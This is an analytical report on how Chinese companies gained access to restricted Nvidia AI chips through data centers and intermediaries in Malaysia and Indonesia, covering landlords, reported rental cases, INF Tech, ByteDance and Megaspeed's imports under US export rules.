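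When a company rents chips from a provider, the provider owns the servers, signs the lease for the data center hall and can cut off the customer. The customer controls its own software and data but cannot ship the servers anywhere.

US rules were most lenient when a Chinese company only rented chips, the arrangement that gave it the least control. Such rentals generally fell outside the export controls. A Chinese company that built a data center or rented space had to acquire servers, and the headquarters rule applied to those purchases. A Chinese company's name on a lease therefore does not prove that it had H100s. It might have used ordinary servers, chips bought before the rule changed, or machines that belonged to someone else. When a Chinese company rented chips, the landlord's tenant list showed only the rental company.

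News reports often don't distinguish between building a data center and renting space in one. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rents space from Bridge Data Centres in a data center at Sedenak Tech Park in Johor. In June 2024, Malaysia's trade minister described that data center as one that ByteDance had developed, according to Bernama's *ByteDance plans RM10 bln investment in AI, to make Malaysia regional hub* (2024).

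### Bridge Data Centres and GDS

Bridge is based in Singapore and owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital. Bain bought it in 2019 and made it the overseas branch of Chindata Group, whose other branch ran data centers in China, according to the property news site Mingtiandi. Bain took the group private in 2023. ByteDance had long been Chindata's largest tenant, Mingtiandi also reported, so Bridge followed an existing Chinese customer to Johor.

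GDS is a Chinese data center company whose customers include many Chinese internet companies. It opened its first Johor site in 2023 and began developing a second in 2024, according to DayOne, its renamed international arm. In early 2024, Bridge had 69% of Johor's live capacity and GDS had 23%, according to DC Byte. By October 2025, the two companies' combined share had fallen to 58% of the state's built capacity, according to Knight Frank figures in w.media's *Johor data centers 99% taken up* (2025).

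GDS's calls with investors give the best account of the tenants. In August 2024, GDS (2024) reported 206 megawatts of new orders in Johor in a single quarter and 388 megawatts of customer commitments across its international business. Its chief executive, William Huang, told analysts that the business had five customers and that three Chinese companies, which he did not name, made up around 70% of the mix. If he meant 70% of contracted power, the Chinese companies had reserved about 270 megawatts. He can't have meant 70% of customers, since three out of five is 60%.

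Most of those halls did not exist yet. Customers were using 101 megawatts in August, and 103 out of 431 megawatts when GDS (2024) reported again in November. At 1.25 kilowatts per accelerator, 103 megawatts could power about 82,000 accelerators if the halls held nothing else, which is unlikely because the tenants also run video and shopping services. The large Chinese orders of 2024 are therefore evidence of plans for 2025 and 2026. They can explain only a limited part of the chip imports in 2024, unless customers bought the servers long before the halls were ready.

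GDS controlled the international business, now called DayOne, for almost the whole period. In October 2024 it agreed to bring in $1 billion from outside investors, which would reduce its share to about 37.6%, and by April 2025 it held a non-controlling 35.6% (GDS, 2025). The investment firms Coatue and Hillhouse are now DayOne's two largest shareholders, and the company is preparing to list its shares in the United States at a value of up to $20 billion, according to *DayOne Closes $4.5B Series C as GDS’ Overseas Unit Eyes $20B IPO* (Cole, 2026). The landlord's nationality matters less to the question of who used the chips than it may seem, because a landlord supplies electricity to the servers and normally has no right to run anything on them. But a Chinese landlord has sales staff who know Chinese customers, which helps explain why those customers came to these buildings.

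In February 2026, Bridge told its banks in a letter that it had replaced its tenant Megaspeed, the Singapore chip buyer under investigation in the United States, with the American cloud provider Zenlayer. People who knew of the letter described it to reporters, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer*. The letter gave the exact size of the lease, 68.4 megawatts, because the loan depended on steady rent. The reports did not make clear what would happen to the Nvidia servers in the hall.

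### ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei

Of the four big Chinese cloud companies, ByteDance has the best-documented presence in Johor. Bridge Data Centres broke ground on the Sedenak campus in November 2021 and opened the first of three buildings on October 20, 2022, with ByteDance as the main tenant, according to *Bridge Data Centres And Bytedance Celebrate Grand Opening* (2022), a release from MIDA, Malaysia's investment agency. The full campus has a planned capacity of 110 megawatts. At the opening, a ByteDance representative spoke about serving people around the world while protecting their privacy and security, and did not mention AI.

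Chindata's campus opened less than two weeks after the first US chip rule, but construction had begun eleven months before the rule. Chindata had told investors in 2021 that the campus would supply at least 80 megawatts to one client. ByteDance therefore can't have ordered the building in response to the rule, though it could have changed its plans for the halls later, since most of them were still unfinished in early 2023.

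In 2024, Malaysia's trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, announced after meeting a TikTok vice president that ByteDance proposed to invest about 10 billion ringgit ($2.13 billion) to make Malaysia a regional AI hub. He said it would spend another 1.5 billion ringgit ($317 million) to expand its data centers. ByteDance gave no details of the data center investment, according to the trade publication DCD. The minister did not say how much of the money would go to buildings, servers or staff, and an announced sum is weaker evidence than a lease or a customs record.

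Alibaba opened a cloud region in Malaysia in 2017 and one in Indonesia in 2018, well before the US restricted AI chips. Knight Frank's 2023 report mentions that Alibaba was already present in the Kuala Lumpur market, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google were still preparing to open there. Alibaba later announced plans for a third Malaysian data center within three years, according to DC Byte's *Market Spotlight SIJORI* (2025). It has also reportedly rented chips from Megaspeed, so its own data centers may provide only part of its computing in the region.

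Tencent and Huawei focused more on Indonesia. Tencent opened its first data center in Jakarta in 2021, and in November 2024 it promised to invest $500 million in the country by 2030, partly to build a third data center. Huawei opened a cloud region in Jakarta in November 2022 and promised $300 million over five years. Both companies said the spending would support Indonesia's digital economy.

Huawei's expansion into the same markets as its competitors suggests that a Chinese cloud company could want data centers in Southeast Asia even without easier access to American chips. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, so sellers needed a license to supply it with Nvidia's restricted chips in any country. It also makes its own AI chips.

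### Commercial reasons and access to chips

Much of the demand for data centers in Johor began in Singapore. Singapore's data centers were using more than 7% of the country's electricity when the government stopped approving new ones in 2019, according to KPMG's *Beyond capacity* (2026). It lifted the ban in 2022 but at first allowed only 80 megawatts of new capacity, with another 300 to follow. GDS won a share of the 80 megawatts and in 2024 expected to open its Singapore building at the end of 2026. By comparison, Bridge had built its first Johor building in 314 days. The ban redirected projects across the border because companies in Johor could still serve customers in Singapore while avoiding Singapore's limits on land and power, according to the law firm White & Case's *What is propelling Malaysia’s data centre boom?*

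Malaysia's working data center capacity rose 80% in the first half of 2024, and the consultancy Cushman & Wakefield attributed the growth to demand from Singapore, fast construction, ready infrastructure and low costs, according to Retalk Asia (2024). Bridge and DayOne could build especially quickly and cheaply because they used Chinese suppliers, according to Knight Frank. The speed suited Chinese customers who wanted to move in soon.

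American companies were coming to Malaysia too. The country secured $31.6 billion of digital infrastructure investment in the first ten months of 2024, according to Knight Frank figures reported by Caillavet, and large technology companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle accounted for $23.3 billion of it. These companies could buy Nvidia chips at home, so they must have had reasons other than access to chips for choosing Malaysia. Most of their spending was still planned, however, while Bridge and GDS, which had Chinese tenants, already had buildings in operation.

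Serving users outside China is another plausible reason, especially for ByteDance. TikTok has a large audience in Southeast Asia, and videos load faster from a nearby server. Governments have also pressed TikTok to keep user data out of China. According to Knight Frank, social media companies took 61% of the 260 megawatts leased in Johor in the first half of 2025, and AI accounted for the rest. These categories overlap, because a social media company also uses accelerators to recommend videos and may train language models in the same building.

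None of this fully explains why a Chinese company would train AI models in Johor, since training can take place far from users and China had room for it. GDS told investors in November 2024 that customers had moved into just over 70% of its space in China, and Huang said companies developing models could use remote parts of the country where land and electricity were available. If a Chinese company could have installed the same chips at home, it would have had little reason to train in Malaysia. Restricted chips were the main thing it could get there but could not lawfully import into China.

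US officials took this possibility seriously early on, and BIS gave it as one of the reasons for the headquarters rule. By March 2025, Washington was asking Malaysia to make sure that Nvidia servers reached their intended data centers and did not "suddenly move to another ship," as Zafrul told the Financial Times, according to Fortune. He and the digital minister formed a task force to tighten the rules for data centers. Washington's request was mainly about servers leaving Malaysia, so it is weak evidence about why Chinese companies rented buildings there.

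In August 2024, Huang told investors that the demand came partly from regional expansion and partly from "spillover from the US which is mostly AI related." "Spillover" probably refers to demand from American companies that could not find enough capacity at home. But three of GDS's four Johor customers were Chinese, and Huang did not explain what AI work those three intended to do.

The length of the leases suggests that tenants wanted more than temporary access to chips. GDS said its new contracts last 10 to 15 years, much longer than the useful life of an accelerator. Signing such a lease only to use a gap in US rules would be a considerable risk, since BIS was already discussing that gap in public. Demand has also remained strong under tighter controls so far. Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chip exports in July 2025, but a year later Knight Frank found only 0.7% of Johor's rentable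 space vacant. In October 2026 DayOne doubled its bank financing for Johor to 30 billion ringgit (Hsiao 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*).

Those developments are a weak test of the chip explanation, because Chinese companies could still rent chips in Malaysia throughout that time. The US rule of November 2026 on data centers that serve Chinese companies is a better test. If Chinese tenants in Johor mainly serve overseas users with ordinary servers, they should keep their leases. If they came for restricted chips, some of them should leave or ask to sublet. The available capacity figures all predate the rule.

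Chinese companies probably had several motives for building in Malaysia and Indonesia, and the mix changed over time. Singapore's limits on new data centers and demand from overseas users are enough to explain the first Chinese campuses, which companies planned before the US restricted the chips. Access to chips probably explains a growing share of the AI orders after 2022. Wanting that access doesn't imply diversion, since renting H100s in Johor was generally lawful.

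### Indonesia

Indonesia has a far larger population than Malaysia but a smaller data center market. Its industry association put the country's working capacity at about 300 megawatts in late 2024, according to The Jakarta Post. Customers leased 93 megawatts in Indonesia and 429 in Malaysia in 2024, about four times the 22 and 113 megawatts leased in 2022, according to Knight Frank.

More recent numbers are hard to reconcile. KPMG estimated that Indonesia had 202 megawatts of "AI-ready" capacity in early 2024, meaning space with enough power and cooling for dense racks of accelerators. That would be two-thirds of all operating capacity by the association's count. KPMG also put the AI-ready share at 10% to 12% of total capacity, which would make the total about 1,700 to 2,000 megawatts. The total may include planned projects, or the AI-ready figure may be too high. Estimating a number of chips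 from either figure would be unwise.

The capacities in KPMG's list of leading operators add up to about 370 megawatts, including buildings under construction. The Indonesian company DCI has the most, with 119 megawatts. About two-thirds of the capacity in the three main regions is around Jakarta, and 30% is on Batam, an island close to Singapore. The list is incomplete because it omits DayOne, which had already signed up a large customer on Batam.

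Jakarta mostly attracts companies that serve Indonesians. Indonesia's data protection law has increased demand for local storage, and a 2019 regulation sets out when data may go abroad. Chinese cloud providers that want Indonesian banks or shops as customers therefore have good reason to open data centers there, as American providers do. The data centers of Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei thus have a clear local purpose, although a provider can also use spare machines for customers in other countries.

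Batam's data center market resembles Johor's at an earlier stage. In the third quarter of 2024, GDS signed a contract there with what it called a leading global technology company, which committed to 34 megawatts and reserved another 38. Huang said the building was designed for the most advanced AI technology, with liquid cooling and an average of around 20 kilowatts, apparently per rack, which is enough for about two eight-accelerator H100 servers. In August he had confirmed to an analyst that the company's Indonesian customer was international rather than Chinese. The best-documented AI building on Batam in this period is therefore evidence of demand from outside China. Huang mentioned Chinese interest in the island that November, but as part of future sales. By July 2025 Batam's total pipeline had passed 460 megawatts, according to w.media's *Johor still dominates growth story in SIJORI*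 (2025).

US rules put Indonesia and Malaysia in the same group, so a company seeking only lawful access to chips could have chosen either. But most of the new demand went to Johor, and in July 2026 about a fifth of Jakarta's rentable space was empty, compared with 0.7% of Johor's. Cost, speed and closeness to Singapore evidently influenced where companies went within the region, even if chips influenced their decision to leave China.

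Market surveys would not reveal a small cluster in Jakarta with a Chinese user. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so a hundred of them need only about a megawatt, which is less than the rounding in most national estimates. Journalists investigating the companies involved first reported that a Chinese company was using AI servers belonging to Indosat, an Indonesian telecom company.

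## Reported cases of Chinese companies using chips in Malaysia and Indonesia

The Wall Street Journal published two detailed accounts of Chinese companies using Nvidia chips in the region, one about Malaysia in June 2025 and one about Indonesia that November. In both, the Chinese company rented chips that stayed in Southeast Asia. Both arrangements go back to 2024, but the Indonesian servers were not in place until October 2025. Only the Malaysian account is therefore evidence that a Chinese company was using such chips in 2023 or 2024.

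### Hard drives flown to Malaysia

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives in a suitcase, as Huang and Lin reported in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (2025). The 60 drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. The engineers' employer, a Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. The engineers loaded the data onto the servers and later went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the parameters of the trained model.

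The amount of data is often overstated. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives a total of 4.8 petabytes, 60 times too much, because it counts 80 terabytes on each drive. The 80 terabytes was the total across all 60 drives, or about 1.3 terabytes per drive, which is an ordinary size.

The engineers flew because they thought sending the data over the internet could take months. Sending 80 terabytes would take about 74 days at 100 megabits per second and about a week at ten times that speed, so the explanation is plausible if the company's connection out of China was slow or expensive. The company had also spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program, because large changes would be difficult once the drives had left.

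If each server held the usual eight accelerators, the developer had about 2,400, or 15% of the number Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. That is enough for serious training, although the servers would draw only about 3 megawatts.

The developer first used the same data center in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. On a trip that year, its engineers carried the drives in one piece of luggage. Late in 2024, Nvidia and its vendors began to check more strictly who was using the chips, and the data center asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead, which both sides thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer then registered a company in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. For the 2025 trip, the engineers divided the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs.

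Huang and Lin based this account on people involved in the planning and on a corporate registry document. The document supports what they wrote about the new company's directors and parent, but it cannot show who used the servers. The rest of the account depends on the participants, who were in a position to know. But the reporters did not name the developer, its subsidiaries or the data center, so outsiders cannot check the story, and none of these companies has had to answer it in public. The reporters also did not give the chip model or the number of servers rented in 2024.

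Renting the servers generally required no US license, and the chip controls did not stop the engineers from taking the trained model home. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, said of Chinese companies' remote access to American chips, "This was something we were consistently concerned about." The headquarters rule would still have covered a transfer of the servers to the developer's subsidiary, and the Malaysian directors and offshore parent would have made such a transfer harder to recognize. But the account describes a rental. The companies also had another reason to hide the Chinese customer, because a vendor can refuse to supply a data center even when the law allows the sale.

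In May 2025, two months after the trip, the Commerce Department issued guidance warning US companies to take steps to prevent customers from using their chips to train Chinese AI models. The department did not respond to the reporters' questions about the case. An Nvidia representative made only the general argument that the world's cloud services should run on American technology rather than foreign competitors' technology.

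### Malaysia's reply

Malaysia's trade ministry had not answered the reporters either, but it issued a statement on June 18, less than a week after the article appeared. The ministry said it was checking with other agencies whether anyone had broken local laws, according to The Star's *Miti probes alleged breach involving Nvidia-powered AI chips* (2025). It also said that AI chips and servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, the main Malaysian law on exports of sensitive goods. Bernama, the national news agency, carried the same statement in *MITI Probes Alleged Breach Involving Nvidia-powered AI Chips*.

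A Malaysian company therefore generally needed no permit under that law to send such a server abroad, and had even less need of one to rent the server out within Malaysia. Malaysian officials had no duty to enforce the US rules on shipments to China. Malaysian records from 2023 and 2024 are also of limited use as evidence, because exporters did not have to apply for permits that would have named the buyer.

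The ministry said that data centers could make their own commercial decisions but that circumventing export controls was illegal, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). It is unclear how that prohibition applied to this case, since the servers were not controlled goods in Malaysia and had not left the country. The ministry also offered to help other governments monitor trade in goods that they control. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Beijing requires Chinese companies to follow local laws and opposes pressure on other countries to restrict cooperation with China.

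In July, the trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said Malaysia had found no evidence yet of large-scale AI chip smuggling, according to Free Malaysia Today's *No evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025). His ministry was working with customs, the police and the communications regulator, and had asked the United States for help. He thought the growth of Malaysia's data centers might have raised suspicions abroad. His statement does not contradict the hard-drive report, which did not describe any smuggled chips.

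### INF Tech and the Blackwell servers in Jakarta

The Journal's second investigation concerned INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health. Its founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen born in China who heads the AI institute at Fudan University. INF gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*.

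Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian server maker partly owned by the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur. Aivres sold 32 server racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, the Indonesian telecom company, for about $100 million. Each rack is a GB200 system with 72 chips, so the sale included 2,304 chips. The price was about $43,000 per chip, including the rest of the rack.

Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres found a customer for them, according to people who spoke to the Journal. Representatives of Fudan University took part in the negotiations, but INF signed the contract. People briefed on the project expected INF to train models for finance and scientific work such as drug discovery.

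Aivres sold the racks in mid-2024, according to Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen* (2025). Tom's Hardware did not date the sale, and neither account dates INF's contract. If Indosat waited for a customer before buying, INF had probably committed itself by mid-2024 too. The sale was an advance order, since Blackwell systems were not yet shipping. Indosat had the racks installed in October 2025. The Journal's subtitle that November described the chips as "ready to help" the Shanghai group, according to The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2025), so INF had probably done little or no work on them yet.

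PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reported that the servers were delivered to China, which would have been an unlicensed export. The report appears to be mistaken. Tom's Hardware and Fudzilla both placed the racks in Jakarta, and Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, told the Journal that INF never gets physical access to the chips.

Lawyers told the Journal that the deal was legal as long as INF did no work on military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Exports to Indonesia did not need a license, and none of INF, Indosat and Fudan was on the Entity List. The headquarters rule apparently did not apply either, because Aivres sold to an Indonesian company affiliated with the Qatari telecom group Ooredoo, not to a Chinese subsidiary. The least settled question is whether the deal was a rental or a transfer to INF. Indosat bought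 the whole cluster with one Chinese customer already lined up, which is economically close to a purchase by INF, and BIS had not specified when a rental becomes a transfer. The best argument that it was a rental is that Indosat controlled the hardware.

The condition about military work is hard for anyone outside INF to check. INF said it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Nvidia said its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive products. Sinha said that all foreign customers, American or Chinese, face the same regulation, and that Indosat supports those that clear it. Aivres did not respond to the Journal.

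Critics of the deal argue that Beijing can compel any Chinese company to cooperate with the state. This argument supports changing the rules but does not show that INF broke them. Kendler, a lawyer at Mayer Brown (*How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules*, 2025), told the Journal that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let the government examine the customers in such deals. Without it, she said, the government was leaving the checks to companies. Tom's Hardware went further and wrote that the rule would have prevented the deal.

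The INF case is better documented than the hard-drive case because the main companies are named and most of them responded. Sinha's remark about physical access confirms that INF was a customer, and INF did not dispute the arrangement in its published reply. The information about the price, the order of events and Fudan's part in the talks still comes from unnamed people.

### What Indosat announced in 2024

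Indosat had presented its work with Nvidia as a project for Indonesia. In February 2024 the two companies signed a memorandum of understanding to build "sovereign AI" infrastructure, or computing that a country controls itself. Governments, companies and startups would get access to the chips, according to Lukman (2024), in *Pioneer in Indonesia, Indosat collaborates with NVIDIA for sovereign AI infrastructure*. In March Indosat announced it was ready to install Blackwell chips, and Sinha described this as a commitment to "national sovereignty," according to Suparman (2024), in *Indosat Leads with NVIDIA's GPU Computing*. The Jakarta Post published both articles in collaboration with Indosat, so they are good evidence of how the company wanted people to see the project but weak evidence of who would use the chips.

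Within months of the March announcement, if Fudzilla's date is right, Indosat ordered 32 Blackwell racks for a company in Shanghai. The announcements of sovereign computing were therefore a poor indication of who would rent the first large group of Blackwell chips. The order does not make them false, because the February text also included a promise to provide Nvidia's platform to "enterprises across the region," which could include foreign customers, and Sinha told the Journal that the racks would support AI tools for Indonesia and Southeast Asia. Indosat also has a domestic AI project, Sahabat AI, an open-source language model built around Indonesian languages that it developed with the Indonesian technology company GoTo, according to Fortune (2026).

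The INF contract was probably large for Indosat's chip rental business, which had revenue of $28 million in 2025 and $33 million in the first half of 2026 (Hancock, 2026, *Qatar's Ooredoo, Nvidia, and Nokia unveil multi-billion-dollar AI compute platform*). To recover $100 million over four years, the racks would have to bring in $25 million a year before the costs of electricity and staff. If INF pays at that rate, it accounted for more than a third of the business's revenue in early 2026. The business now has $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion in contracted revenue, but its customers' names are not public, so the Chinese share is unknown.

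INF also wanted to rent computing power in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to people familiar with its plans. Getting new chips into the region has since become harder. In November 2026, as US controls tightened, Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to hold back server shipments to Indonesia and other Southeast Asian countries, according to Almira's *Nvidia Tahan Pengiriman Server Chip ke RI dan 3 Negara ASEAN* (2026).

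### ByteDance and other customers

Reports about ByteDance in Malaysia in 2023 and 2024 mostly concern buildings and investment. The clearest account of ByteDance renting specific chips there came in March 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, would install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia for ByteDance, with roughly 36,000 chips, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. Aivres was again the supplier.

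That deal would involve about sixteen times as many chips as INF's. Aolani would own and operate the servers, and Nvidia said that ByteDance could lawfully use them if the cluster complied with US export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion, but Aolani told the Journal that it was operating with about $100 million of equipment. It was unclear who would pay for the expansion. If ByteDance paid, the deal would be closer to a purchase, though Aolani would still legally own the servers. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 chips in Indonesia.

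The deal shows how much computing power ByteDance wanted in the region by 2026, but not how much it wanted in 2024. According to Asia Times, a columnist for the Chinese financial site Eastmoney wrote in 2026 that Aivres also supplies computing capacity in Southeast Asia for ByteDance and Alibaba. The remark included no dates or quantities.

Huang and Lin mentioned two smaller arrangements in Malaysia. In early 2025, a Beijing technology company took over a lease for 200 AI servers that a data center had intended for an American cloud company. In January 2025, Adam Ooi, a director of a Malaysian family office, put $5 million into a fund that buys AI servers and leases them out. The fund's manager signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a Malaysian data center. Ooi said the manager had urged him to move quickly "before the rules tighten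 up."

| Chinese customer | Location and hardware | Date | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed AI developer | Malaysia, about 300 servers in 2025 | First use July 2024, second March 2025 | People involved, a company registry document |
| INF Tech | Jakarta, 2,304 Blackwell chips | Ordered mid-2024, installed October 2025 | Unnamed people, replies from INF, Indosat and Nvidia |
| Unnamed Beijing technology company | Malaysia, 200 servers | Early 2025 | Unnamed people |
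| Customers of a leasing fund | Malaysia, part of several hundred servers | 2025 | A named investor |
| ByteDance | Malaysia, about 36,000 Blackwell chips planned | Reported March 2026 | Unnamed people, statements from Aolani and Nvidia |

Liu reports in *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* that an electrical appliance manufacturer in eastern China ordered 300 servers, each with eight H100s, for $120 million. A Malaysian chip broker arranged for the buyer to set up a shell company in Malaysia that hid its Chinese parent. The headquarters rule covers purchases through front companies like this one. The price of $400,000 per server is almost the same as the value that Malaysian officials put on the servers they seized in October 2026.

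All Eyes on Wagner's open-source investigation *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) found import records of A100 chips that an Indian company sent to Malaysian companies in 2024. It also identified a Chinese buyer of GPUs with an address in Chengdu, but could not find the company. Import records are better than interviews at identifying the product and the importer, but these records end at the Malaysian importer. They do not establish that the A100s went on to China or that a Chinese customer used them.

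### Why most of the reported cases are rentals

People in a legal business can talk more freely than smugglers, who would risk prosecution by giving interviews. Ooi gave his name, and so did Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner who raised money in Dubai and the United States for H100 servers. According to NDTV, his company put more than 300 of the servers into a data center in Brisbane, Australia, and three weeks later a company in Beijing was using them. The publicity could also bring Aw investors and customers.

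Rentals also involve companies that reporters can find and question, whereas smuggling usually becomes public only when customs officers open a mislabeled box or prosecutors file charges. Indosat, for example, has a press office, shareholders and a chief executive who gives interviews. Large American cloud companies are in the same market. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that both companies were offering Chinese companies Nvidia chips in data centers outside China.

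The number of rental stories may also reflect a change in the market. People in the industry told Huang and Lin that smuggling had become more difficult in the months before June 2025, partly because of US pressure, and that this was pushing Chinese companies toward foreign data centers. But these accounts apply to 2025 and don't show how much computing power came from smuggling and how much from renting in 2023 and 2024.

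Reporters tend to find the unusual rentals. Engineers with suitcases full of hard drives make a better story than a tenant who uploads data from an office in Hangzhou, and 2,300 of Nvidia's newest chips attract more interest than a few dozen A100s. Timing also matters, because the Journal published both investigations after the Trump administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, when the use of foreign data centers was a political issue in Washington. Some sources may have wanted stricter rules or to hurt a competitor. These motives would affect which cases became public, but they are no reason to reject what the sources said.

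The reported cases are good evidence that Chinese companies could rent large clusters in both countries and that intermediaries were arranging this by mid-2024, but they account for very little of the hardware. Even if the unnamed developer had rented all 300 servers in 2024, its 2,400 accelerators would equal 1% to 3% of the number that Taiwan's shipments to Malaysia could have contained that year. The space that GDS's Chinese customers had apparently reserved by August 2024 had roughly ninety times the power capacity those servers would need, and no press investigation has established what the tenants later installed there.

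## Megaspeed: chips bought in bulk for Malaysian and Indonesian data centers

Megaspeed International, a chip rental company in Singapore, is the best-documented buyer of AI chips for data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 136,000 chips, according to a Bloomberg count reported in Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). That is nearly 60 times as many chips as INF Tech had in Jakarta. The large purchases began in mid-2024, though most of the chips arrived in 2025. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed sent some of the chips on to China and whether it is really a Chinese company. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not publicly charged it by late November 2026.

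### Separation from 7Road

Megaspeed began as the overseas branch of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company. 7Road's owners include China's central government and several local governments, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). In 2023, about five months after the first US chip rule, 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by businesswoman Huang Le (also known as Alice Huang). That November, her company sold Megaspeed to a Singaporean shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner, according to Thairath Online's report on Bloomberg's investigation.

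The sale took place in November, the month the headquarters rule took effect. Sellers would have needed a license to supply Megaspeed if 7Road had still owned it, but apparently needed none with Tan as the registered owner. The owners may have arranged the sale to comply with the rule or to hide that control of the company had not changed, and the date is consistent with both explanations.

Some evidence suggests that people in China kept running the business. Company filings listed Huang as managing director for only the first eight months, yet US officials still described her as chief executive in June 2025. A human resources manager told The New York Times that most directors were based in China and seldom visited Singapore, and that most clients were Chinese. She said James Tan, the Singaporean director and apparently the same person as Tan Yong Pong, was never in the office. Business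 records and his social media account placed him in Shanghai. Before joining Megaspeed, Huang was executive director of a Shanghai fund that had invested in 7Road.

C4ADS examined the ownership chain in 2026 and concluded that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. This finding is not entirely independent of the newspaper's, because the reporters had used a C4ADS analysis in 2025. Nvidia's compliance team, by contrast, determined that Megaspeed's owner and operator was a company based outside China with no Chinese shareholders.

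Even if Nvidia is right about who owns Megaspeed's shares, it may not know who chose the directors or where the money came from. If the directors ran Megaspeed from Shanghai, the headquarters rule might apply even without a Chinese shareholder, but no court or agency has publicly decided whether it does.

### Speedmatrix's purchases from Aivres

Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in early 2024. Between June 2024 and June 2025, Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology worth nearly $2 billion, according to Malaysian import records that The New York Times obtained from the trade data platform ImportGenius. Most of the chips came from Aivres, the Californian server maker that also supplied INF Tech's racks.

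According to one of the records, which the newspaper published, Speedmatrix imported $25.4 million worth of servers with H800 chips on June 27, 2024. Aivres had flown them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The H800 was Nvidia's modified chip for China, so these servers may have been stock that Aivres or its suppliers could no longer sell there after the second US chip rule.

The record lists the HS code as 8471.80, not the 8471.50 that Nvidia uses, so at least one large exporter of AI servers used the class that Taiwan's "computer systems" figures seem to follow. The shipment left from Los Angeles, so Taiwan's export figures would not include it, and Megaspeed's purchases from Aivres may be largely additional to the Taiwanese totals.

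WireScreen, a corporate data company, identifies Aivres as the US subsidiary of Inspur, a major Chinese server maker. The US put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023 for trying to acquire American technology to build supercomputers for the Chinese military. Legal experts told the newspaper that Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips freely because it is based in California and records its sales as a US company. The headquarters rule did not stop its sales to Malaysia either, because that rule depends on who receives the chips, not who owns the seller. Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, described a customer that changed its name after the US blacklisted its Chinese parent. Aivres fits that description.

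A supplier's Chinese ownership is a reason to look more closely at a sale, but it reveals little about where the servers went. The same is true of Speedmatrix's offices. At its registered address outside Kuala Lumpur, reporters found a run-down storefront with a construction company's sign. At its other office, in a Johor shopping mall, an administrator could not explain what the company did. But a company that keeps its servers in leased data centers needs little office space. The customs records are much stronger evidence because they identify the product, price, seller and importer, but they don't track the goods beyond their arrival in Malaysia.

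### Why the totals differ

Published totals for Megaspeed range from nearly $2 billion to $13.3 billion, mostly because they measure different things.

| Total | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion (The New York Times) | Speedmatrix's imports of restricted Nvidia technology into Malaysia | June 2024 to June 2025 |
| At least $4.6 billion (Bloomberg) | Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware into Malaysia and Indonesia | 2023 to November 2025 |
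| $13.3 billion (Reuters) | Contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions in internal records | 2024 and 2025 |

C4ADS dates the $4.6 billion to 2022 through 2025, but Bloomberg's count starts with Megaspeed's launch in 2023.

Bloomberg's $4.6 billion total covers a longer period and a second country, but that explains only part of the difference from the newspaper's figure. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of the Bloomberg report. Those purchases would total at least $2.3 billion, but the import records behind the newspaper's figure contain only about $1 billion for the nine months that include those six weeks.

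The lower total must therefore omit more than $1 billion of hardware. Some of it may have gone to Indonesia, entered Malaysia through companies other than Speedmatrix, or arrived after June. ImportGenius may also have missed some shipments. Bloomberg used a different data company, Big Trade Data. The two investigations found the same general pattern, but neither total is precise enough to show whether a few thousand chips went missing.

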